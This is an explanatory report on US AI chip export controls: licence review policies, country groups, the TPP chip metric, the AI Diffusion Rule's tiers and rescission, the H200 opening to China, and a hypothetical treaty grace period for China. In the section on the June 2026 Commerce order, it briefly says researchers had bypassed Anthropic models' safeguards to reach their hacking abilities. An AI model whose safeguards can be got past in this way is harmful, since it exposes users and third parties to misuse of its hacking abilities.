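# US AI export-control tiers and the idea of a treaty grace period for China

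## Export licences, country groups and treaty grace periods

Export controls require government permission to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), with China as the main target. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups by how much the US government trusted them, with China in the most restricted group. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Older, separate controls on China remain, and the government tightened them the same day.

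Environmental treaties also sort countries into groups, but they classify China very differently from US export controls. The ozone and climate agreements treat China as a developing country, and they require less of developing countries or require it later. Proposals for an international agreement on AI already draw lessons from the ozone treaties. If such an agreement gave China more time to comply while US law limited its access to technology, how useful would the extra time be, and could the two policies coexist?

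### Why governments control chips

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why a government that wants to steer AI would start with compute. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and can be shared without giving up the original. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Officials can measure compute in a way they cannot measure the quality of an algorithm. Only a few firms dominate the key steps of chip production, including chip design and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest features.

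The same authors concede that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, that some dangerous narrow models need little compute, and that controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. China has both the motive and the means to build its own. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China together control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. A treaty that counted China as a developing country would therefore make an allowance for one of the two leading producers.

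### What an export licence is

An export licence is a government's permission for a transaction that its rules would otherwise forbid. The American system is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), summarises the Act, which gives the President authority over exports and directs him to use it mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and runs the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of items that may need a licence.

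The Commerce Department can require a licence for exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which an item changes hands within a foreign country. A distributor in Singapore who resells American AI chips to a buyer in Shanghai may therefore need a US licence, just as the manufacturer would have needed one for a direct sale.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes list-based controls, which cover particular technologies, from end-use and end-user controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with the item or who the buyer is. The chip rules use both kinds. They also contain licence exceptions, which allow exporters who meet the conditions to ship without applying for a licence.

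### How the regulations group countries

The controls also depend on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists countries in lettered groups, most of which have numbered columns.

| Group | What it records |
|---|---|
| A | Mostly membership of the arrangements through which supplier states coordinate controls on conventional arms, missile, chemical, biological and nuclear technology |
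| B | A long general roll of countries, without China or Russia |
| D | Countries of concern, by reason: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4), US arms embargo (D:5) |
| E | Countries that Washington regards as supporters of terrorism or has put under a unilateral embargo |

Group C is empty. The others overlap, and a country can appear in both A (trust) and D (concern), as Israel, Taiwan and Kazakhstan do. Chip rules refer to specific columns within the groups. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required licences for advanced chips bound for countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6.

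D:5 is the column that matters most for China. BIS takes the names in it from the State Department's arms-embargo notices, and the State Department's list prevails if the two differ. The most restricted destinations for AI chips are therefore identified by a list about weapons, which also includes Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes. The chip rules add Macau by name.

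This sorting does not depend on what China says about itself or which international bodies it has joined. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, but Column A:4 lists the group's members except China, Russia and Belarus.

A company also cannot escape its country group by operating abroad. Under the headquarters test, the chip rules treat a firm as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore faces the restrictions that apply to China, even though Germany itself does not face them.

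### How officials decide on an application

An exporter subject to a licence requirement must apply for a licence, and whether officials grant it depends largely on the licensing policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under case-by-case review, they judge the application on its facts, with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

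BIS used three licence review policies in the 2023 chip rule. It adopted a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations, though the headquarters test excluded Chinese-owned firms in those destinations from the presumption of approval. BIS reserved case-by-case review for certain items.

A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban because officials can still approve some licence applications. According to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a House committee complained that officials were approving too many applications for firms on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. The committee wanted a presumption of denial to mean refusal in essentially every case for these firms.

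The policy also affects whether companies apply. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and others of similar or lower performance from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau, subject to conditions. In its Federal Register notice (2026), BIS predicted 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed. Counts of refused licences therefore understate the exports that a presumption of denial prevents, since some sellers never apply.

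### How the rules measure a chip

The regulations need some way to tell an AI chip from an ordinary processor. Their main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

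MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. AI models consist largely of such steps. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. 2 × MacTOPS is usually the headline speed on a manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

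Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled class. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also fall into it if their performance per square millimetre is high enough.

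Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, is an example of how TPP is calculated. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the faster version. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS tells exporters to use the rate without this shortcut, called the dense rate, which is half as high, at about 989 trillion. Multiplying 989 by the 16-bit length gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The chip's 64-bit speed of 67 trillion operations a second would give only about 4,300, but the highest result counts.

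Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance), a yearly allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, equalled roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP each. This suggests that officials can add TPP across chips and so set a limit for a whole shipment, customer or data centre.

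### Differentiated obligations and grace periods

Treaties can also set different duties for different groups of countries. These differentiated obligations are usually lighter or later for developing countries. A grace period gives some parties extra time before a duty binds them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, let qualifying developing countries, including China, begin its original cuts ten years after the other members.

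A country with a grace period has still accepted the duty. It knows the date the duty becomes binding, and the other members agreed to the delay when they joined.

US export controls produce a superficially similar result that can usefully be called de facto differentiation. One state's trade law treats countries differently, without a treaty or those countries' consent. "De facto" describes the international position, since the regulations are binding law inside the United States. No treaty makes the D:5 countries a class, and China never agreed to be part of it.

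The purposes also differ. Extra time in an environmental treaty makes it easier for poorer countries to join and comply. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the chip controls as an effort to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities.

A single government can also loosen or tighten its export rules quickly. In May 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, though its text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone,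 and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. China could not rely on US licensing policy staying the same from one year to the next, whatever date a treaty had set for it.

When companies asked for longer notice before new chip controls took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in its 2023 rule that a six-month delay to the original controls would have allowed buyers in China to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. A treaty's grace period would apply to governments rather than exporters, but an agency that regarded six months as a security risk would probably scrutinize a concession of several years.

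### A hypothetical treaty and actual controls

No AI treaty with a grace period for China exists. The texts under discussion are researchers' proposals, and not all of them leave obvious room for one. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, forbids every party to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) draws more directly on the ozone treaties but departs from them on timing. The Vienna Convention, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, imposed no binding cuts. The paper argues that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential, so an AI agreement could require restrictions from its first stage. That reasoning also counts against a long grace period for any country, since AI changes far more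 in ten years than refrigerants did.

The treaty is therefore hypothetical, but the US controls already apply. Suppose an agreement capped the size of training runs for most members from 2028 and for China from 2033. US regulations impose duties on exporters, resellers and data-centre operators, not on the Chinese state, so a later treaty date for China would not by itself change what those companies may sell. For five years China could train larger models than most other members, but it would still need US permission to buy the best American chips. The value of those years to China would depend on how much computing power it could produce at home or obtain elsewhere. The United States would have to accept a cap on its own training runs five years before its main rival faced one.

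## How the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries, and how it ended

At the end of 2024, an American company could ship AI chips to a Polish or Portuguese buyer without the US government's permission, because the chip controls applied only to China, other countries of concern and companies headquartered there. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, would have changed that. It gave exporters until 15 May to comply.

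### One licence requirement, three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the rule. The rule requires a licence to send the most tightly controlled class of AI chips, which includes Nvidia's H100, to any destination. Exceptions and review policies ease that requirement for some countries and leave it fully in force for others. Commentators called the resulting groups of countries tiers.

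| Tier | Members | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence needed for companies based in the tier; presumption of approval for other applications |
| Middle | Every country in neither of the other tiers, including Poland, Portugal, Israel, India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | Presumption of approval up to a national allocation, then denial; separate routes for small orders and approved data centres |
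| Bottom | The arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

BIS's reasons for its choice of the top tier included measures against diversion and shared security interests, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Diversion means passing a chip on to someone who could not lawfully have bought it from the original seller. For the bottom tier, BIS reused D:5 and Macau from its earlier chip rules. All other countries went into the middle tier. Portugal, for example, was there because BIS had not put it in the top tier, and BIS did not need to make a finding against it.

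CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, compared the tiers to classes of travel, in which middle-tier countries could upgrade to business class but not to first, and China could not board. The upgrade stood for a larger allocation, which BIS could grant to governments that gave it security assurances. BIS had no countries on its list of those that had given assurances when it issued the rule.

### What each tier could import

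Once a top-tier buyer had signed a single certificate, sellers could ship to it without applying for a licence. The certificate included a promise not to pass the chips to a company from outside the tier without US permission. This exception depended on ownership as well as location, so an Indian company's data centre in London did not qualify.

Under a small-order exception, each middle-tier buyer could receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. BIS counted orders from all sellers towards this limit and defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Sellers had to tell BIS about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 H100s.

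Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a national allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. With the H100's rating of about 15,800 TPP, the conversion is simple:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on export controls* gives the same figure of 50,000 chips per country. The allocation capped the total over three years, so a country that used all of it in 2025 would get nothing more under it in 2026 or 2027. BIS counted only chips it had licensed, so small orders and chips that arrived before 2025 did not count. A chip with twice the H100's TPP would use twice as much of the allocation. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further applications unless the country's government had given security assurances, which could raise the cap by up to 100 per cent.

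Every middle-tier country got the same default. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Luxembourg.

BIS also tried to stop companies from reserving allocation they might never use. An applicant had to submit a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Licences for these chips would last one year, while most export licences last four.

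### Ceilings for approved data-centre operators

The largest quantities of chips could reach middle-tier countries through data centres whose operators the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted in advance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips going to approved operators did not count against the host country's allocation. Approved operators no longer needed a licence for each purchase, but each had its own ceiling.

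Companies from the top tier could apply for universal status, which let them build in any country outside the bottom tier. They could put at most 25 per cent of their total computing power outside the top tier and at most 7 per cent in any single middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with chips equal to one million H100s could install the equivalent of up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in a single country such as Malaysia. That company alone could bring more chips into Malaysia than the country's whole default allocation.

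National status was open to companies from any country outside the bottom tier and covered one country at a time. Its ceilings were absolute numbers that rose every quarter until 2027.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country with full security assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
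| National operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

In return for these ceilings, operators had to accept close supervision. They had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, use server rooms without windows, and report their chip holdings twice a year. Operators with national status also had to give BIS a list of their customers. If they were outside the top tier, their government needed an arrangement with the US government, and either government could end that arrangement.

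Several conditions concerned China directly. Operators had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in bottom-tier countries. They had to report most investments from those countries, and they could not have ties to foreign military or intelligence bodies that BIS restricts.

### The control on model weights

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that encode its capabilities. Someone who steals an advanced model's weights can run it without paying to train it. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule created a new worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

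The 50,000 H100s of a middle-tier allocation, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed (a plausible rate for a large training run), would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The chip allocation alone would not have stopped a middle-tier country from training a model of that size, but other provisions restricted such training. Approved operators needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model outside the top tier, or to rent chips to a company based outside it for training one. The rule also warned every cloud provider to treat such a customer as a red flag. Approved operators could still sell access to finished models over the internet. The middle tier could therefore run AI on a large scale, while most training of the strongest closed models would stay in the top tier.

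For weights, there were effectively only two groups. BIS would presume denial for any end user based outside the top tier, so a Polish company and a Chinese one faced the same policy. Their countries differed in that a top-tier company could keep its own weights in a secure data centre in Poland but not in China.

The rule did not control open models, so any developer could publish a model's weights for anyone to download, including people in China. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open model. If a Chinese company had released a very strong open model, the US control on closed American models would have loosened automatically. This made some sense, since there is little point in guarding a model when an equally good one is free.

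### What the rule changed for China

China was in the AI Diffusion Rule's bottom tier, but the 2023 chip rule had already subjected it to a presumption of denial and the headquarters test. A seller who wanted to ship H100s to Shanghai would have faced the same policy in December 2024 and in June 2025. With a customer in Warsaw, however, the seller would have gone from needing no licence to working with allocations and exceptions.

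In the preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (FR Tracker, 2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it was expanding existing chip controls and adding new ones on model weights. BIS said in its announcement that the change extended the need for authorisation to "a broad set of additional countries".

Much of that expansion was still about China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* argues that the rule targeted the diversion of chips through grey-market sellers in third countries. If only countries of concern need a licence, anyone in a neighbouring country can buy chips without one, and BIS may not learn of the purchase until the chips have moved on. National allocations, customer lists and reports of large shipments would have given officials a record of who bought what, and the caps would have limited how many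 chips could be diverted through any one country.

The rule did add some restrictions on China itself, including the new licence requirement for closed weights. BIS also widened its foreign direct product rule, under which a chip made abroad with American technology is subject to US law, to cover advanced chips sent to any destination. This gave the United States jurisdiction over such a chip made in Taiwan, wherever its first buyer was.

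### The case for the rule and the objections

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented a security aim and a commercial one. The administration wanted to stop countries of concern from using American AI for weapons, cyber operations and mass surveillance, and it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". In the rule's preamble, BIS connected the two aims by arguing that the same models could bring large economic and social benefits if vetted companies held them in secure conditions. BIS also said that a three-year schedule of allocations would make the rules predictable for industry.

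Outside government, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supported the basic approach in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*. It reasoned that because the most advanced models need so much computing power, chips were the most promising way to steer AI capability towards the United States and its partners. This argument is strongest for training models and weaker for running finished ones, which takes far fewer chips per customer.

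Allies objected to their place in the middle tier. Poland is a NATO member that borders Ukraine, yet it had the same default allocation as Vietnam. CSIS listed this problem under "collateral damage". Defenders of the rule could point out that Poland would have been allowed to import 50,000 H100s by default, or 100,000 with assurances, not counting small orders and chips installed by approved operators. For most countries, the practical limit was much higher than the headline cap. This answers only part of the complaint, because an ally would still have needed American approval for a strategic technology, and BIS had set no allocations for the years after 2027.

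The split within the European Union was harder to defend. Only ten of the 27 member states were in the top tier, although goods normally move freely between all of them. Under the top-tier certificate, a Dutch company could not have transferred its chips to a Czech one without permission from Washington. The best argument for the split is that member states enforce EU export controls themselves, and some do it better than others. BIS could have addressed this by asking the states with weaker enforcement for specific improvements, as it planned to do through its security assurances.

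Another objection was that caps would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. A government that had used up its allocation might turn to Huawei, and the revenue would help Chinese firms improve their chips. The government would then tend to keep buying from Huawei, because its software and staff skills would have developed around Huawei's hardware. The rule partly addressed this by requiring operators who wanted the highest ceilings to give up advanced Chinese chips, but that condition would not have deterred a buyer who had stopped seeking American approval. How much the objection matters depends on whether Chinese makers could spare competitive chips for export. It was a stronger argument against permanent caps than against a three-year limit.

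Companies complained about the cost. Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that global firms would need redundant systems for different regions, which would add vendors and complexity. The administration replied that its exceptions would streamline both large and small orders. That was a fair answer for a company buying a few hundred chips in Germany, but a multinational with data centres in many countries would have had to track ownership, location and running totals for each one.

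The rule never went into operation, so these predictions were never tested, and how much smuggling it would have prevented or how many customers US companies would have lost is unknown.

### Non-enforcement, and a ruling from Congress's auditors

The Trump administration abandoned the rule days before exporters had to start complying. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* dates the announcement to 12 May 2025, while the law firm Pillsbury dates the press release to 13 May. Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. It told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and, according to Morrison Foerster, promised to formally rescind and replace it.

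The press release did not repeal the rule, because an agency normally has to publish a new rule to remove an existing one from the regulations. The rule therefore remained in the regulations, but exporters had been promised that it would not be enforced.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, whether the press release containing that promise counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Congress can then strike a rule down by joint resolution, which needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

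On 12 May 2026, according to Pillsbury, GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet a final action and so was not ready for review. But GAO concluded that the instruction to stop enforcement was a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress. The instruction applied to every company that the AI Diffusion Rule covered, concerned future conduct, and suspended duties that the companies would otherwise have had. GAO rejected the argument that the instruction was merely internal procedure, citing Commerce's statement that its action would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third ...".

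The decision increased exporters' legal risk, although it did not lead BIS to start enforcing the tiers. Pillsbury advised that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute. In principle, a later administration could have pursued a company for shipments that the current one had said it would ignore. Pillsbury also noted that companies would arguably have relied on the press release, making such a case awkward to bring.

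### Formal rescission

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. This removed the worldwide licence requirement and, with it, the legal basis for the tiers and allocations. BIS also deleted the control on closed model weights.

BIS kept two parts of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's November 2026 alert. One is a licence exception for companies that make, develop or store chips on their way to permitted customers, which companies in the supply chain had wanted. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which preserves American authority over chips made abroad.

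In January 2025 the law firm Gibson Dunn had warned clients not to assume that the change of president would make the rule irrelevant. Its *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the policy concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump officials. The concern about diversion outlasted the framework. The rule that abolished the tiers also imposed licence requirements on five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips would be diverted from them.

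### The June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models

Between the GAO decision and the formal rescission, Commerce briefly imposed a control that treated allies and adversaries alike. The order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company that it needs a licence without changing the regulations for anyone else. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

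Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, this letter put British and Chinese users in the same position. The rule would have let a British company receive closed weights through the top-tier exception, and it did not restrict ordinary access to a model over the internet.

According to press accounts that Mayer Brown cites, the order was prompted by a report that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could reach their hacking abilities. Anthropic objected to the procedure. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) included the company's statement that the order did not specify the national security concerns. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process based in statute.

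Mayer Brown found the letter's legal reasoning new in two respects. Commerce treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. It also treated remote access as an export, although BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. One of the letter's two legal grounds was the risk of use by military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That risk could justify controls on those countries more easily than controls on Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

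On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also limiting its newest model to vetted partners at the government's request. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model family. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5.

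The control was withdrawn after eighteen days. Users regained access, but the withdrawal did not settle whether BIS may treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that access to the most capable models is now a privilege that the country producing them can withdraw within days, even from its allies.

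## How the controls on China work now

The end of the AI Diffusion Rule changed little for Chinese companies trying to buy AI chips. The controls that restrict them are older than the tiers. During 2026, BIS loosened those controls for one class of chip and tightened them for rented computing power.

### From an arms embargo to chip controls

In June 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush suspended American arms sales to China. Congress wrote the suspension into law the following February. No president has ended it, though a president can do so by reporting to Congress that China has made progress on political reform or that ending it is in the national interest.

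China is in Country Group D:5 because of that embargo, not because of anything it did with AI, and keeping a promise about AI would not take it out of the group.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to write a rule requiring licences for AI chips because the embargo alone did not stop anyone from selling processors to China. It issued the first such rule on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes the rule's scope, which included advanced chips and the computers that contain them. BIS also restricted the equipment for making such chips. In a later press release, BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability both to buy and to manufacture advanced chips.

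The 2022 rule applied only to processors that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market with slower connections and sold them without a licence. In October 2023 BIS replaced this test with one based on TPP and performance per square millimetre, which brought both chips under the controls. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, an alert from that month by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that BIS kept the strict China-wide licence requirement from 2022 and extended the controls to more products and countries. The press at the time expected further updates at least once a year.

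The 2023 rule took effect on 17 November and gave D:5 its present role in chip licensing. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

### Chips made outside the United States

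Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which involves two checks. The first is whether the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Almost every advanced chip meets this condition because leading chip factories depend on American machines and design software. The second is the chip's destination, which has mattered much less since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the rule worldwide for advanced chips. That change remained in place after the AI Diffusion Rule was rescinded.

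An AI chip can be under US jurisdiction without its seller needing a licence. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Warsaw is subject to US regulations, but the seller does not need a licence if the buyer is Polish and has no Chinese parent. The seller would need one to ship the same chip to Shanghai, even if it never passes through the United States and no American company takes part in the sale.

The rule is much harder to apply inside China. It doesn't cover chips that a Chinese factory makes without American technology. Even when a factory does use American machines, US officials have little practical power over its sales within China.

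### The headquarters test and the guidance of May 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule accidentally created doubt about whether the headquarters test still applied. BIS had introduced the test in November 2023 as a control on end users. In January 2025, the rule moved the test, for the most tightly controlled chips, into the same paragraph as its new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, the Commerce Department promised not to enforce the new requirements, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt still needed a licence.

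On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters still had to apply the headquarters test to sales of advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. This requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover it. BIS added that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

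Sellers therefore have to investigate ownership as well as addresses. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised them to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, wherever the customers operate. If a buyer in Singapore belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by a group headquartered in Beijing, the controls on China apply to that buyer.

### The January 2026 opening for the H200

President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched to case-by-case review of license applications for qualifying chips on 15 January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was on sale in the United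 States when BIS published the rule.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can fetch data from its memory. It matters most when a company runs a finished model, because the processor has to read the model's weights repeatedly as it produces an answer. A chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory would spend much of its time waiting for data. The H200 performs arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has faster memory, so TPP alone does not distinguish them.

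| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The figures follow from the manufacturers' published speeds. BIS names the MI325X and the H200 as examples, and the limits are just above the MI325X, so officials probably set them to fit chips already on the market. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

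### What an exporter has to certify

An exporter who wants case-by-case review must supply a long certification or commit to providing it before shipping. Otherwise, BIS applies the presumption of denial.

Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer. It must also show that the sales will not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for Americans. These conditions limit China to the supply that American companies do not want to buy.

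The chips also may not go to military or military-intelligence users, or to weapons programmes. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must describe the building's security and list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus or Macau.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. It is unclear how this would work for developers that publish their weights, as many Chinese developers do, because anyone can download the weights and an application cannot list every possible recipient.

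Finally, an independent laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial interest in the sale. As Pillsbury points out, it can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. The test can show that a chip is no faster than the exporter claimed, but BIS depends on information that the exporter collects from the buyer to know who will use the chip in China.

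H200s bound for China travel from Taiwan to the United States and then back across the Pacific, both because of the testing requirement and because the new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and for shipments from other countries. The chips incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the tariff gives the government a share of the sale without taxing the export directly.

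### The 50 per cent cap

The rule also caps exports of each product to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. BIS measures both amounts in total TPP, counting from the first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. For a single chip model, this is the same as counting units.

Suppose American users have received one million H200s:

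1,000,000 × 50% = 500,000 H200s

500,000 × 15,800 = 7,900 million TPP

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier country such as Poland would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP for three years, with a presumption of approval for exports within it. China's ceiling in this example is ten times as high, but the exporter must first satisfy all the other conditions, and BIS can still refuse every application within the 50 per cent cap.

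The cap rises as American customers buy more H200s and stops rising when they move on to newer chips. The performance limits do not rise unless BIS changes them. The opening therefore gives China access to a fixed generation of hardware, in quantities that depend on past American demand for it.

### What Washington licensed and Beijing accepted

By May 2026, Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips under its licence, which would allow a maximum of about a million chips in total.

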